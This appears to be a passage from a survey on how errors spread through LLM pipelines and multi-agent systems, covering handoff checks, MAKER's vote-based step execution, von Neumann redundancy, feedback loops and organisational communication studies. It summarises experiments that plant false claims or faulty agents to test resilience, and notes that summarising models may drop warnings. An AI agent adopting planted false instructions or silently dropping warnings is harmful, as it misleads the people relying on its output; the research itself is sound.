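The checks after extraction, computation and writing flagged 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the planted errors. If they had worked independently, they would have caught 89% together, since only 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893, or 10.6%, of the errors would have escaped all three. In fact they caught 76.9%, 1.5 points more than the first check alone. They mostly flagged the same errors, as one would expect from three copies of one program with the same reference values. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes such correlated failures as an uncontrolled problem in pipelines with several checks.

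The 10.7% is a share of all 346 errors, including those that had already disappeared, though Singh and Pawar take it as evidence that errors are almost impossible to recover once they are in prose. The table shows the share of planted figures still in the text after each stage.

| Output of | No checks | Check at every handoff |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| Computation | 92.2% | 70.2% |
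| Writing | 65.9% | 24.6% |
| Review | 60.7% | 16.2% |

Only about a quarter of the planted figures remained when the last check ran. If the errors it flagged were among them, it found 43% of those remaining. The same calculation gives 78% for the first check and 74% for the second. Detection got worse in prose, but by much less than the original figures suggest.

Singh and Pawar's results seem to conflict with their advice to invest in the first check before any other. They give this advice because the first check found nearly everything that the three found together. But after it had flagged three quarters of the errors, 70.2% of the planted figures were still in the computation stage's output. The largest drop came after the second check, although that check found almost nothing new. Of the planted figures that remained after computation, 35% were still there after the writing stage with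 checks, compared with 71% without. Perhaps repeating a correction worked when giving it once had not. Or the computation stage may have printed the wrong figure beside the right one, and the writing stage then dropped the wrong one. A run with only the first check would show how much the other two added, but the study doesn't include one.

The checks also lowered the quality of the reports, from 4.44 with the end check to 3.93. The end check couldn't affect the text, so its 0.28-point lead over the unchecked chain must again be chance. The true drop may be closer to 0.23 points, measured from the unchecked chain's 4.16. Only 1 of the 266 flagged values was right, so false alarms don't explain the drop. In 87 cases, though, the wrong figure disappeared and the next stage didn't supply the right one, which left a gap in the report.

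The quality score measures only whether a report is internally consistent. A fluent report built on the 69 can get full marks, while one that leaves out the cost figure loses some. Singh and Pawar expect the checked reports to do better on a score that includes accuracy, which seems likely because more than three times as many of them were free of planted errors.

### One move per call

A check can cover a whole stage or a single small step within it. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) checked the smallest possible steps, using a system called MAKER. They tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 2^20 − 1, or 1,048,575, moves.

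MAKER calls a language model separately for every move. Each call contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and the model has to return the next move and the resulting position. Software puts that answer into the next call, so the calls form a strict chain with more than a million stages.

By the product rule, a model that gets 99% of moves right has practically no chance of finishing. MAKER therefore samples several answers for each move and accepts the first to lead every other answer by k votes.

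To find out how often the right answer wins, take the worst case, in which all wrong votes go to the same wrong answer. Each vote is right with probability p and wrong with probability 1 − p. Suppose the right answer wins after a wrong votes and a + k right ones. That exact sequence of votes has the probability p^(a+k) × (1 − p)^a. Now swap every right vote for a wrong one and the reverse. The wrong answer wins instead, and the new sequence has the probability p^a × (1 − p)^(a+k). The first sequence is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the second. This ratio is the same for every sequence, whatever its length, so it also gives the overall odds that the right answer wins. Turned into a probability, that is

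p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

With p = 0.99, each additional vote of lead multiplies the odds by 99:

| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong move | Success over a million moves | Average votes per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically 0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically 0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 36% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.1 |

Raising the required lead from three votes to four takes a third more votes and turns a probable failure into a near-certain success. A chain 99 times as long needs only one more vote of lead for about the same chance of success. A less accurate model needs a larger lead. If p is 0.9, a success rate above 90% over a million moves requires a lead of eight and about ten votes per move.

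### How small the steps should be

Voting on longer pieces of work is harder because whole answers have to match. If each move is right with probability p, a call that covers m moves gets them all right with probability p^m, and wrong answers can differ in many places. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the whole task costs 1/p^(m − 1) times as much as it would with one move per call. At p = 0.99, the factor is 1.09 for ten moves per call, 2.7 for a hundred and about 23,000 for a thousand.

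By this formula, ten moves per call would cost only 9% more than one move per call. In practice ten might be cheaper, because the formula leaves out the cost of repeating the rules and the strategy in every call. But it also assumes that the model stays just as accurate when its answers get longer, which Meyerson and colleagues doubt. Small steps are clearly better than very large ones, but the smallest possible step isn't necessarily the best.

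The same reasoning applies to the extraction stage of the reporting chain. Suppose it has to copy 40 figures and gets each one right 98% of the time. The whole table is right only 45% of the time. If the stage instead copies each figure in separate calls and accepts a value only once it leads by three votes, the formula gives a 99.97% chance that the whole table is right. This holds only if the errors are independent, and on a badly scanned page they wouldn't be.

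### What happened over a million moves

Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't write out long reasoning before it answers, and required a lead of three votes. MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves without an error. One successful run can't establish a success rate, but the votes behaved much as the theory predicts. The first three votes settled most moves, and the number still undecided fell exponentially after that.

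MAKER also discards any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or has the wrong format before it counts as a vote, and asks again. Meyerson and colleagues discard malformed answers, which many systems try to repair, because they had noticed that such answers often came from confused reasoning. In one example, the model thought it could move a disk that had another disk on top of it. It therefore found three legal moves instead of the one described in the instructions, and argued in circles until it ran out of space. About one in ten answers above 700 tokens was wrong, compared with roughly one in a thousand shorter ones.

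Discarding a good answer by mistake does very little harm here, because the replacement is almost certainly right too. Rework hardly ever spoils correct output, so by the break-even condition even a crude check is worth having. One of MAKER's format rules also checks content, by rejecting any position in which one of the 20 disks is missing or appears twice.

Long answers were too rare to affect the average error rate much. Discarding them helped mainly by reducing the number of moves that the model got wrong repeatedly. If errors had been independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on at most one or two moves. The actual number was much higher when the software accepted long answers, and especially when it repaired malformed ones. In an earlier test on 10,000 moves, the model never got the same move wrong in two separate runs, but a sample of that size can easily miss a few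 troublesome moves in a million.

Move 10,241 was the worst of them and needed 18 votes. The position listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and in some answers the model mistook the bottom disk of one stack for the top one. Meyerson and colleagues print two of these answers in full. In both, the model proposes the same illegal move, but one answer has the moved disk at the start of the list and the other has it at the end, so the software counted them as different answers. This split the votes for the illegal move, which helped the right answer win.

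### When voting on small steps works

Someone has to know the steps in advance. In this experiment, every call contained a complete strategy: move the smallest disk to the next peg, then make the only legal move that doesn't involve it, and repeat. A few lines of ordinary code can do the same. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this and say they wanted to test whether models can carry out a plan, not whether they can find one. In a smaller experiment on multiplication, where answers are also easy to compare, agents also voted on how to divide each problem into simpler ones. With enough votes, they got every product of two five-digit numbers right and reached 95% on six-digit numbers.

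The position on the pegs also contains everything the next call needs. Few tasks are like this. If a language model writes a long report one sentence per call, each call needs to know what the earlier sentences said and what the later ones are meant to cover.

To count votes, the software must detect when two answers agree. That is simple for a move or a number, but two good paragraphs about the same results will almost never match word for word. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a language model could decide whether such answers are equivalent, but vote counting would then have its own error rate.

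Finally, voting works only if the right answer is more likely than any single wrong one. If the model picks the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes lowers the chance of a right result to 23%, and requiring a lead of ten lowers it to under 2%. A single such step is enough to spoil a million-step run. Rewording the instructions between votes may help if the wording caused the error, but if a blurred scan caused it, the stage needs a better copy of the filing.

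### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

The idea behind MAKER is much older than language models. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (lectures given in 1952, printed in 1956), the mathematician John von Neumann asked how to build a dependable computer from parts that sometimes fail. He began with a memory unit whose errors accumulate like those in the row of relays described earlier.

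His simplest remedy is to build three copies of a machine and let a further component pass on the majority result. If each copy is wrong with probability η, at least two are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. But the component that takes the vote can fail too, with probability ε, so the error rate after the vote is

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

If each copy is wrong 5% of the time and the voting component fails 0.5% of the time, the result is wrong 1.2% of the time. Voting again at later steps brings the error rate down to just above 0.5%. It can't go lower, because the result can't be more reliable than the last component that handled it. If the voting components fail more than one time in six, repeated voting raises the error rate towards 50%.

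This remedy also requires too many parts to be practical, since each additional step triples the number. A calculation 160 steps deep would need about 2 × 10^76 times as many. Von Neumann therefore replaced each wire with a large bundle of wires and counted a signal as "yes" if at least 93% of them carried it. He estimated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, built from components that fail 0.5% of the time, would need bundles of about 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors.

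With MAKER's rule, a lead of six votes would give the same reliability for parts that fail 0.5% of the time. The difference arises because ordinary software counts MAKER's votes and almost never miscounts, whereas von Neumann had to build his voting components from the same unreliable parts as everything else. A chain in which a language model decides which answers agree, or which answer is best, is closer to von Neumann's machine. Its result can't be more reliable than that last decision, however many answers it samples.

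Von Neumann assumed that components fail independently and at a constant rate, though he called this assumption unrealistic. He was particularly concerned about networks with feedback, in which a component's output can return to it later. Errors may then reinforce one another instead of cancelling out, and the machine can keep repeating a mistake.

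## Sending work back to earlier stages

Feedback repairs an error only if several steps in a row succeed. Suppose the review stage of the reporting chain has the company's profit from the filing, 45, and detects that the report gives 39. The review stage has to identify which stage is responsible and send it a description of the error. The extraction stage then has to reread the filing and replace the 69 with 63, and the later stages have to redo everything they built on the 69.

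If the review stage detects 70% of errors from earlier stages and sends 60% of those to the right stage, which repairs 80% of what it gets back, one pass through the loop corrects 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 34%, of the errors. Perfect detection alone would raise this to 48%, and perfect routing alone to 56%.

After a correction, it is easy to neglect updating everything that depends on it. If the computation stage updates its table but the writing stage changes only the sentence about costs, the report may still contain a paragraph about falling profit. Redoing everything avoids this problem, but it also gives every stage a new chance to make an error. The success rates used earlier were 90% for extraction, 99% for computation and 98% for writing. At those rates, if a false alarm sends a correct report back to extraction and all three stages run again, the new report is wrong 13% of the time.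 If the report goes back only to the writing stage, it is wrong 2% of the time. False alarms therefore do more harm the further back they send the work, which raises the break-even error rate for the check. A record of which figures depend on which others lets the chain redo only the affected parts.

### What to send back

A rejection with no explanation only gives the extraction stage a second attempt. In the earlier example of a table with 40 figures, extracting the whole table again gets every figure right only 45% of the time. If the message identifies the one wrong figure and the stage rereads only that one, the table is right 98% of the time, which is the stage's accuracy on a single figure. Neither message helps if a blurred scan makes the stage misread the figure the same way every time.

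An error message from a program can be more specific, for example "profit does not equal revenue minus costs". This message almost certainly means there is a mistake, but any of the three figures could be wrong. A critique written by a language model can cover faults that no program tests for, but it can also be mistaken. "Costs look too high for this kind of company" would be fair criticism of the cost figure of 69, but a reviewer that makes it will also flag companies whose costs really did rise sharply.

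A corrected value is the most convenient feedback a reviewer can send to an earlier stage, but also the most dangerous. If the reviewer's value is wrong too and the extraction stage adopts it, one wrong number replaces another. The new number may also fit the rest of the report better, so the next check is less likely to catch it. A stage that has the source should check a proposed value against it before using the value.

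A reviewer can ask a question without knowing the answer or even being sure there is an error. For example, "Which line of the filing does the 69 come from?" sends the extraction stage back to the filing. If the figure was right, the stage names the line and nothing else changes, so a false alarm does little harm. This works only if the stage checks the filing. A language model can instead defend its first answer from memory, or abandon a correct one because someone questioned it.

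### Questions at the handoff

The AgentAsk system relies on such questions to get doubtful values verified before the next agent builds on them. To design it, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) had annotators examine the messages between agents in 824 execution logs, and sorted the errors into four types. The reporting-chain examples in this table are illustrations.

| Type of error | Example | Share in the logs | Share in the tests | Settled by one question |
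|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data gap: a detail is missing | A figure arrives without its unit | 29.1% | 36.8% | 82.5% |
| Signal corruption: a result is wrong | 69 instead of 63 | 36.8% | 30.9% | 75.4% |
| Referential drift: agents use a term differently | "Costs" includes tax for one stage but not for another | 27.3% | 20.7% | 58.3% |
| Capability gap: the wrong agent has the task | The writing stage has to calculate growth rates | 6.8% | 11.6% | 49.5% |

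The pattern makes sense because the sender can usually supply a missing unit in one message, while a question can't give an agent a skill it lacks. But the last column seems to count a question as successful if AgentAsk saw no need to ask another, so if the extraction stage confidently confirms the 69, the error could count as settled.

AgentAsk is a small language model with about four billion parameters. It first learned to imitate a stronger model's decisions about whether to ask, whom to ask and what to say. Reinforcement learning then rewarded questions that settled the matter and penalised asking too often or needing a follow-up. On a set of programming problems, the multi-agent system scored 79.0% without AgentAsk and 83.6% with it. A version trained only on whether the final answer was right scored 79.7% and took longer.

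Lin and colleagues added AgentAsk to four existing multi-agent systems whose agents ran on GPT-4o-mini. Across five benchmarks in maths, general knowledge and programming, average accuracy rose by 3.3 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the system. When GPT-5 asked the questions instead, the gains were 4.4 to 4.7 points. (The gain of "up to 4.69%" attributed to AgentAsk in the paper's abstract was GPT-5's result.) On school maths problems in one of the systems, AgentAsk added 8% to the running time and 5% to the cost, while GPT-5 added 29% and 34%.

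GPT-5 is much stronger than the agents it questioned, so its questions may have contained hints, but hints probably don't explain the whole effect. On the same school maths problems, accuracy rose by 1.4 points when GPT-4o-mini questioned agents that ran on the same model, by 1.6 with AgentAsk and by 1.8 with GPT-5. The differences between these three gains are within the variation between runs.

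### Corrections that overshoot

Some feedback asks for more or less of something, and then the size and timing of the correction matter. Suppose a report should have 1,000 words and the first draft has 1,200. Let x(t) be the number of words by which draft t exceeds the target. After each draft, the review stage reports the excess, and the writing stage removes g times that amount:

x(t+1) = x(t) − g·x(t) = (1 − g)·x(t)

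If g = 1, the second draft has the right length. If g is between 0 and 1, the length approaches the target from one side. If g is between 1 and 2, each draft overshoots, but by less than the one before. If g is above 2, each draft misses by more than the one before.

Now suppose the review takes so long that the writing stage has already produced the next draft when the comments arrive. It then corrects the current draft by an amount that was right for the previous one:

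x(t+1) = x(t) − g·x(t−1)

| Draft | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g = 0.5, no delay | 1,200 | 1,100 | 1,050 | 1,025 | 1,013 | 1,006 | 1,003 |
| g = 1.5, no delay | 1,200 | 900 | 1,050 | 975 | 1,013 | 994 | 1,003 |
| g = 2.2, no delay | 1,200 | 760 | 1,288 | 654 | 1,415 | 502 | 1,597 |
| g = 0.5, one draft late | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,100 | 1,000 | 950 | 950 | 975 |
| g = 1, one draft late | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,000 | 800 | 800 | 1,000 | 1,200 |

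A full correction fixed the length at once when there was no delay, but with a delay of one draft it makes the length swing between 800 and 1,200 words forever. The third draft is already right, but the writing stage cuts another 200 words because it is reacting to the second. Substituting x(t) = λ^t gives λ² − λ + g = 0. For g above 1/4, the two solutions are complex numbers with squared magnitude g, so the swings die out only if g is below 1. Longer delays require gentler corrections, with the limit on g falling to 0.62 for a delay of two drafts and 0.45 for three.

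Delay is most likely to cause trouble in feedback across runs. Suppose a developer reads last month's rejected reports, finds them too cautious, and changes the writing stage's instructions to make reports bolder. If a colleague already made that change last week, the reports become too bold. Supply chains can swing between shortage and surplus in the same way when companies place new orders before earlier ones arrive. Developers can avoid this by making small changes and waiting to see their effect before making more.

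### When to stop

A loop can also run too long. Suppose 10% of a stage's outputs are wrong, and half of these errors are easy to fix and half are hard. Each round of revision repairs 60% of the easy errors and 2% of the hard ones, but it also spoils 1% of the correct outputs, with the new errors split evenly between easy and hard. The error rate falls to 7.8% after one round and 7.1% after two, barely changes in the third, and then rises. After ten rounds it is 9.1%, and eventually about a fifth of the outputs are wrong. The rate rises because the first rounds repair most of the easy errors, while later rounds keep spoiling correct outputs at almost the same rate.

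The simplest protection is a cap on the number of rounds. In *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?*, Liu (2026) limited a system in which one model directs another to three rounds of investigation and three of revision. Liu also capped the number of tasks the directing model could hand out in a round, after an early run in which it generated 317 tasks for a single software bug and crashed the system.

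Another common rule is to repeat the work until the check accepts it, but on hard cases this can let through errors that the check would usually catch. Suppose the extraction stage misreads a scan every time, in slightly different ways, and the check misses 30% of wrong outputs, independently on each attempt. The chance that a wrong output passes is 30% on the first attempt, but 83% within five attempts. With unlimited attempts, a wrong output will eventually pass. If the stage instead produces the same output every time and the check always rejects it, the loop never ends.

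A cap therefore needs a rule for what happens once it is reached. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a filter that splits messages between agents into single claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. If a claim contradicts these, the filter returns the message to its sender with the evidence and an instruction to rewrite it. After a fixed number of attempts, it drops any claim that is still contradictory. It attaches a warning to claims it can neither confirm nor refute, passes them on, and doesn't use them to judge later messages.

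### When repeated exchange turns an error into agreement

Stopping when all the agents agree is tempting, but agreement may only mean that an error has reached everyone. Xie and colleagues model this like the spread of an infection. In each round, an agent that reads a false claim from one other agent adopts it with probability β, and an agent that already holds the claim drops it with probability δ. If s_i(t) is the probability that agent i holds the claim in round t, then

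s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ)·s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t))·[1 − ∏(1 − β·s_j(t))]

The product runs over all agents j whose messages agent i reads. It gives the probability that none of them passes on the claim, so the expression in square brackets is the probability that at least one does.

If each agent reads k others, the number of believers multiplies by about 1 − δ + kβ per round while few agents hold the claim, so the claim spreads if kβ is greater than δ. With β = 0.3 and δ = 0.4, it dies out if every agent reads one other but spreads if every agent reads three. With k = 1, β = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, it spreads until about two thirds of the agents hold it, when as many agents adopt it as drop it each round.

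For irregular networks, the spectral radius of the connection matrix replaces k. It depends on the loops in the network, and it is zero in a one-way chain because no message can return to an earlier stage. An error can still travel the whole length of such a chain, but the threshold applies to errors that sustain themselves by going around a loop, which requires feedback. For example, the extraction stage's 69 might come back in a critique, and the stage might treat it as confirmation.

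To measure the spread, Xie and colleagues put an outdated notice about a data migration into the first agent's instructions in six popular agent frameworks. In five of them, including some with a reviewer, every agent ended up relying on the notice. The fitted values of δ were between 0 and 0.025, so agents hardly ever dropped the claim.

This was a demanding test, because an agent has little reason to doubt its own instructions, and the later agents may have had nothing that contradicted the notice. When the researchers sent a plain false claim as a message, it took hold in 12% of runs or fewer in nearly every setting, though in one setting it took hold in 46.7%. How far an error spreads therefore depends heavily on its apparent authority and on what evidence the other agents can see.

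Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to reverse as agents build on them. That is plausible, since a late correction contradicts a long record of consistent but wrong work, but their measurement doesn't test it. They counted the rounds of faulty output before someone intervened, and the count rose from 1.0 for an intervention at step 2 to 3.9 at step 6. This count grows with any delay, even if a late correction works as well as an early one. Their filter did keep the error out of the final result in at least 89% of runs.

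Other work also warns against trusting agreement. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes two causes of false consensus: similar models' correlated errors, and agents' tendency to conform to the view that seems to prevail. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* predicts a sudden shift to a collective bias once conformity passes a threshold. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026) reports that group size has nonlinear effects.

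### Faulty agents in different structures

Where an error starts can matter as much as the number of connections between agents. In two frameworks with a central orchestrator, Xie and colleagues found that a false claim planted with the orchestrator reached every agent. When they planted it with a worker, whose errors the orchestrator can stop, the infection rate was only 10% in one framework and 16% in the other.

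In an older experiment, *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared whole structures. They made one agent faulty in each of six systems running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, either by having a language model rewrite the agent's role so that it would make subtle errors or by inserting errors directly into its messages. Performance fell by 23.7% in linear systems, where messages flow one way, by 10.5% in flat ones, where agents talk to each other as equals, and by 5.5% in hierarchical ones, where one agent stands above others that exchange messages.

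Only part of this gap can be due to feedback. Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchical systems' resilience to a higher-level agent that sees several versions of the answer, which is redundancy. The faulty agents also had different jobs. The faulty agent wrote the code in both linear systems, but it was one of two debaters before a judge in one of the hierarchical systems. There were also only two systems of each kind, and one linear system and one flat system handled only programming, where faults did the most damage (a 22.6% drop, against 4.7% for translation).

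The experiment suggests that objections help. Huang and colleagues told agents to challenge the messages they received and added an inspector that reviewed and corrected messages. In the two most vulnerable systems, the combination recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance. Some planted errors improved the results, by as much as 12.1% when the debating system evaluated texts.

### Managers that review and managers that direct

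Liu compared two ways of using a strong model to guide a weaker one on 200 software bugs. The worker, GPT-5-mini, could read and change the code, while the manager, Claude Sonnet 4.6, could only read and write messages.

In the simple loop, the worker attempted a fix, and the manager approved it or sent back comments. In the structured process, the manager first sent workers to investigate specific questions, then read their reports and wrote a plan. The worker changed the code only after this planning, and the manager reviewed the result.

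| Arrangement | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| Worker alone | 51% |
| Worker with review loop | 53% |
| Worker with structured process | 62% |
| Strong model alone | 60% |

The 2-point gain from the review loop could easily be due to chance. The structured process did 9 points better than the loop, and Liu concludes that the manager helps more by directing the work than by reviewing it. In the structured process, information flowed back before the worker had written anything, when correcting a wrong idea took only another question.

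The result needs to be replicated. If the two results are treated as independent samples, the 95% interval for the 9-point difference is about −1 to 18 points, though the comparison may be more precise because both arrangements worked on the same bugs. Liu also changed the simple loop between batches. The structured process used about twice as many tokens, so some of the gain could come from the extra work.

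When GPT-5-mini managed another copy of itself, the pair fixed 21 of 50 bugs, and a single copy fixed 22. The pair used about five times as many tokens for no gain. Liu takes the result as evidence that management without a stronger manager is harmful, but a one-bug difference is weak support for that claim.

Liu also varied how much freedom the worker had. The worker fixed 26 of 50 bugs when it had to follow the manager's instructions exactly, 27 when it could use its own judgment in every round, and 32 when it had freedom in the first round and strict corrections afterwards. Liu warns that identical setups can differ by 10 percentage points on samples this small, so the ranking is tentative. A reasonable explanation for it is that the manager never sees the code, and the worker's first attempt shows where the plan was wrong. In one case, the worker discovered a parameter that the fix depended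 on but the plan did not mention.

### When coordination pays, and what 17.2 means

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of structures. Its revised version covers 260 configurations of nine models, six benchmarks and five structures. One structure is a single agent. In the other four, agents work in parallel without contact, debate as equals, report to an orchestrator, or both debate and report to an orchestrator.

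On financial analysis, an orchestrator raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, parallel agents that did not communicate lowered the success rate from 56.8% to 17.0%, a relative loss of 70.0%. Every other multi-agent arrangement also did worse than a single agent on that task. Averaged over all results, the multi-agent systems did 0.3% worse than a single agent.

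Kim and colleagues attribute the contrast to the structure of the tasks. One agent can study a company's filings while another reads the news, and an orchestrator can combine the results. In the Minecraft task, a single agent can look up a recipe, move the material and craft the object in three steps. Splitting these steps among several agents adds messages that use up a limited budget without adding useful work.

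The study's most robust finding is that adding agents helps less when a single agent already succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. This fits the break-even condition for checks. However, the threshold isn't a dependable rule. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, a single agent succeeded only 34.4% of the time, and adding an orchestrator lowered the success rate to 27.8%.

The study also reports a figure of 17.2 for the parallel agents, which never see one another's work, so no error can pass from one to the next. Kim and colleagues define the figure as an estimate, based on the tokens in execution traces, of the extra work that coordination failures cause. It doesn't count wrong answers, though people often read it as the factor by which errors multiply in a chain of agents. The paper's introduction makes this misreading more likely by describing mistakes that "cascade to the final output".

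| Arrangement | Success rate | Task errors relative to one agent | Trace measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Parallel, no contact | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Debate | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Orchestrator | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Orchestrator and debate | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The third column follows from the success rates. Kim and colleagues put the ratio of task errors at about 1.1 to 1.3. A single agent failed on 53.4% of tasks, so even a system that failed every time would have made only 1.9 times as many errors.

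The trace measure did not significantly predict performance, by itself (p = 0.66) or in combination with the number of tools (p = 0.33). Its interaction with the single agent's success rate was significant before a correction for testing many effects at once (p = 0.02), but not after. These results are only weak evidence that error propagation doesn't matter, because the measure takes just five values, one for each arrangement, and the arrangements differ in many other ways. None of the five is a one-way chain, so the study can't provide an error multiplier for one-way chains.

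## What organisational research found about one-way communication

People in organisations pass work to one another much as the stages of a pipeline do, and researchers have run experiments on this since the 1940s. Some of their findings depend only on who can send what to whom and when, so they should hold for any sender and receiver. Others depend on people's ambitions, memory or rank, and need new evidence before anyone applies them to language models.

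### Drawing from a description

In *Some Effects of Feedback on Communication*, Leavitt and Mueller (1951) asked instructors to describe patterns of six equal rectangles for students to draw without seeing them. In the first of four conditions, the instructor stood behind a blackboard and the students kept silent. In the second, the instructor and students could see each other, but the students couldn't speak. In the third, students could answer the instructor's questions with yes or no, and in the fourth they could ask whatever they liked.

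The accuracy of the students' drawings and their confidence in them both rose with the amount of feedback. Free discussion took the longest, but the extra time shrank with practice. Leavitt and Mueller thought the discussion had given both sides a common language, so they needed fewer questions later. Without feedback, students tended to become hostile.

Feedback could improve accuracy between AI components too, although the hostility is specific to people. A speaker who gets no feedback can't know which details the listener will misunderstand. Suppose a description has 20 details and the listener would misread two of them. To prevent this without feedback, the speaker has to explain all 20 more fully, whereas a listener who notices the two unclear details can ask about just those. Questions save this effort only if the listener notices the problem, because they won't ask about a detail that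 seems clear.

The drawing task became a popular classroom exercise. Tesch, Lansky and Lundgren (1972) tested it under controlled conditions in *The One-Way/Two-Way Communication Exercise: Some Ghosts Laid to Rest*. They also found that two-way communication was more accurate but slower than one-way communication.

When people can already reply to each other, faster feedback may add little. Chapanis and Overbey (1974), in *Studies in Interactive Communication*, gave 16 pairs of students practical problems, such as assembling a rubbish-bin carrier from instructions that only the partner could see. Half the pairs could interrupt each other, and the other half had to wait until the partner gave up the line. Freedom to interrupt did not change how long the pairs took or how many words they used, though they split those words into more and shorter messages. With eight pairs in each group, the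 experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. Everyone could eventually reply, so it compared faster with slower feedback and did not test the effect of removing feedback altogether.

### Five people and one symbol

Groups can also differ in who can write to whom. Leavitt (1949), in *Some Effects of Certain Communication Patterns upon Group Performance*, built on a mathematical description of such networks by his supervisor, Alex Bavelas. Five students each received a card showing five of six possible symbols. Each card lacked a different symbol, so only one symbol appeared on all five, and every student had to learn which. Four cards still left two candidates, so each student needed information from all five cards.

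The students sat around a table with partitions and passed notes through slots. Leavitt blocked some of the slots to create a circle, a row (which he called a chain), a Y, and a wheel, in which four people could write only to the person at the centre. Notes could travel in both directions through every open slot, even in the row. Five groups worked in each network, and each solved 15 problems.

Any such network of n people needs at least 2(n − 1) messages, or eight for five people. It takes n − 1 messages to bring all the information to one person and another n − 1 to tell everyone else the answer. A one-way row would need four, but only the last person would know the answer, and nobody earlier could find out that someone had miscopied a symbol. Leavitt also worked out that groups could save time only by sending more messages. In a wheel, for example, the four outer people can all write at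 once, but the person at the centre must then write four replies, one after another.

The wheel groups sent few messages, were well organised and had a clear leader. The circle groups sent many messages, behaved erratically and had no leader, but their members enjoyed the work more. People at the edge of a network were the least satisfied, which Leavitt attributed to their lack of independence. This finding is about people, whereas the network's structure determines the minimum number of messages.

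The wheel, which resembles an orchestrator with four workers, looks like the better design on this task. But the symbols were easy to name, so a note meant the same thing to its sender and its reader. Macy, Christie and Luce (1953) removed the easy names in *Coding Noise in a Task-Oriented Group*. Five people had to find the one kind of marble they all held. The marbles had plain colours at first, but later they were streaky and hard to describe.

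Errors rose sharply in all the networks. The circle groups then reduced them by working out common names for the marbles, while the wheel groups improved much less. Suppose two people in a wheel both report a "greenish" marble but mean different ones. The person at the centre concludes that they have the same marble. Someone has to ask what "greenish" means to discover the mistake, and the two people can't write to each other.

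The extra messages in the circle were therefore wasteful when everybody already used the same code, and valuable when they had to develop one. This explanation could apply to any senders, human or not, that learn from one problem to the next. A language model that starts every run with the same instructions would lose any vocabulary it had developed, unless someone saved it.

### Conclusions without their evidence

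In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon used the term "uncertainty absorption" for what happens when someone draws a conclusion from evidence and passes on only the conclusion. The reader can then hardly judge whether the conclusion was right, and mostly has to decide how far to trust the person who drew it. March and Simon pointed out that this gives influence to whoever is closest to the evidence, whatever their formal rank. In the reporting chain, the extraction stage is closest to the evidence.

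Uncertainty absorption can mislead a reader even when every report is reasonable. Suppose three departments each work on one part of a project, and each thinks there is a 30% chance that its part will be late. Each reports "on schedule", since that is more likely. A director who reads the three reports will expect the project to finish on time. But if the risks are independent, the chance that at least one part is late is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The director can't calculate this because the reports leave out the percentages.

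Any component that reports only its most likely answer absorbs uncertainty in the same way, whether it is a person or a program. Organisations have a good reason to do this, since a director who read all the evidence would have no time for other work. They therefore need to choose which doubts to pass on. A department with a 1% risk of delay can safely write "on schedule", but one with a 30% risk should report that figure.

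### Bad news on the way up

People also have reasons to keep doubts to themselves. *Upward Communication in Industrial Hierarchies* (Read, 1962) compared what 52 managers and their subordinates saw as the subordinate's main problems at work. Ambitious subordinates communicated their problems less accurately, especially when they did not trust their manager. In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees, of whom 85% remembered a time when they felt unable to raise an important concern with their boss. A common reason was fear of seeming negative or damaging a relationship.

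Other people pass on bad news but soften it. Snow, Keil and Wallace (2007) surveyed software project managers for *The Effects of Optimistic and Pessimistic Biasing on Software Project Status Reporting*. Their answers implied that the managers biased 60% of their status reports and made a project look better than it was twice as often as they made it look worse.

All three studies rely on what people said about their own work, and none measured how much a warning loses at each level of a real hierarchy. But even mild reluctance adds up, because a warning reaches the top only if every level passes it on, just as a project in one of Sah and Stiglitz's hierarchies needs approval from every level. Suppose 200 of 1,000 projects are in trouble, and each of three levels passes on 80% of the warnings it receives. The director receives warnings for 102 of the troubled projects. The other 98 are among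 the 898 that seem fine, so 11% of the good reports are false.

The multiplication comes from the structure, so it would also occur in a chain of summarising models that each dropped a fifth of the warnings. But the 80% figure depends on people's motives, so a designer can't use studies of employees to estimate it for a language model. A model has no promotion to lose, but it may drop a warning for other reasons, such as an instruction to be brief.

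### The bullwhip effect

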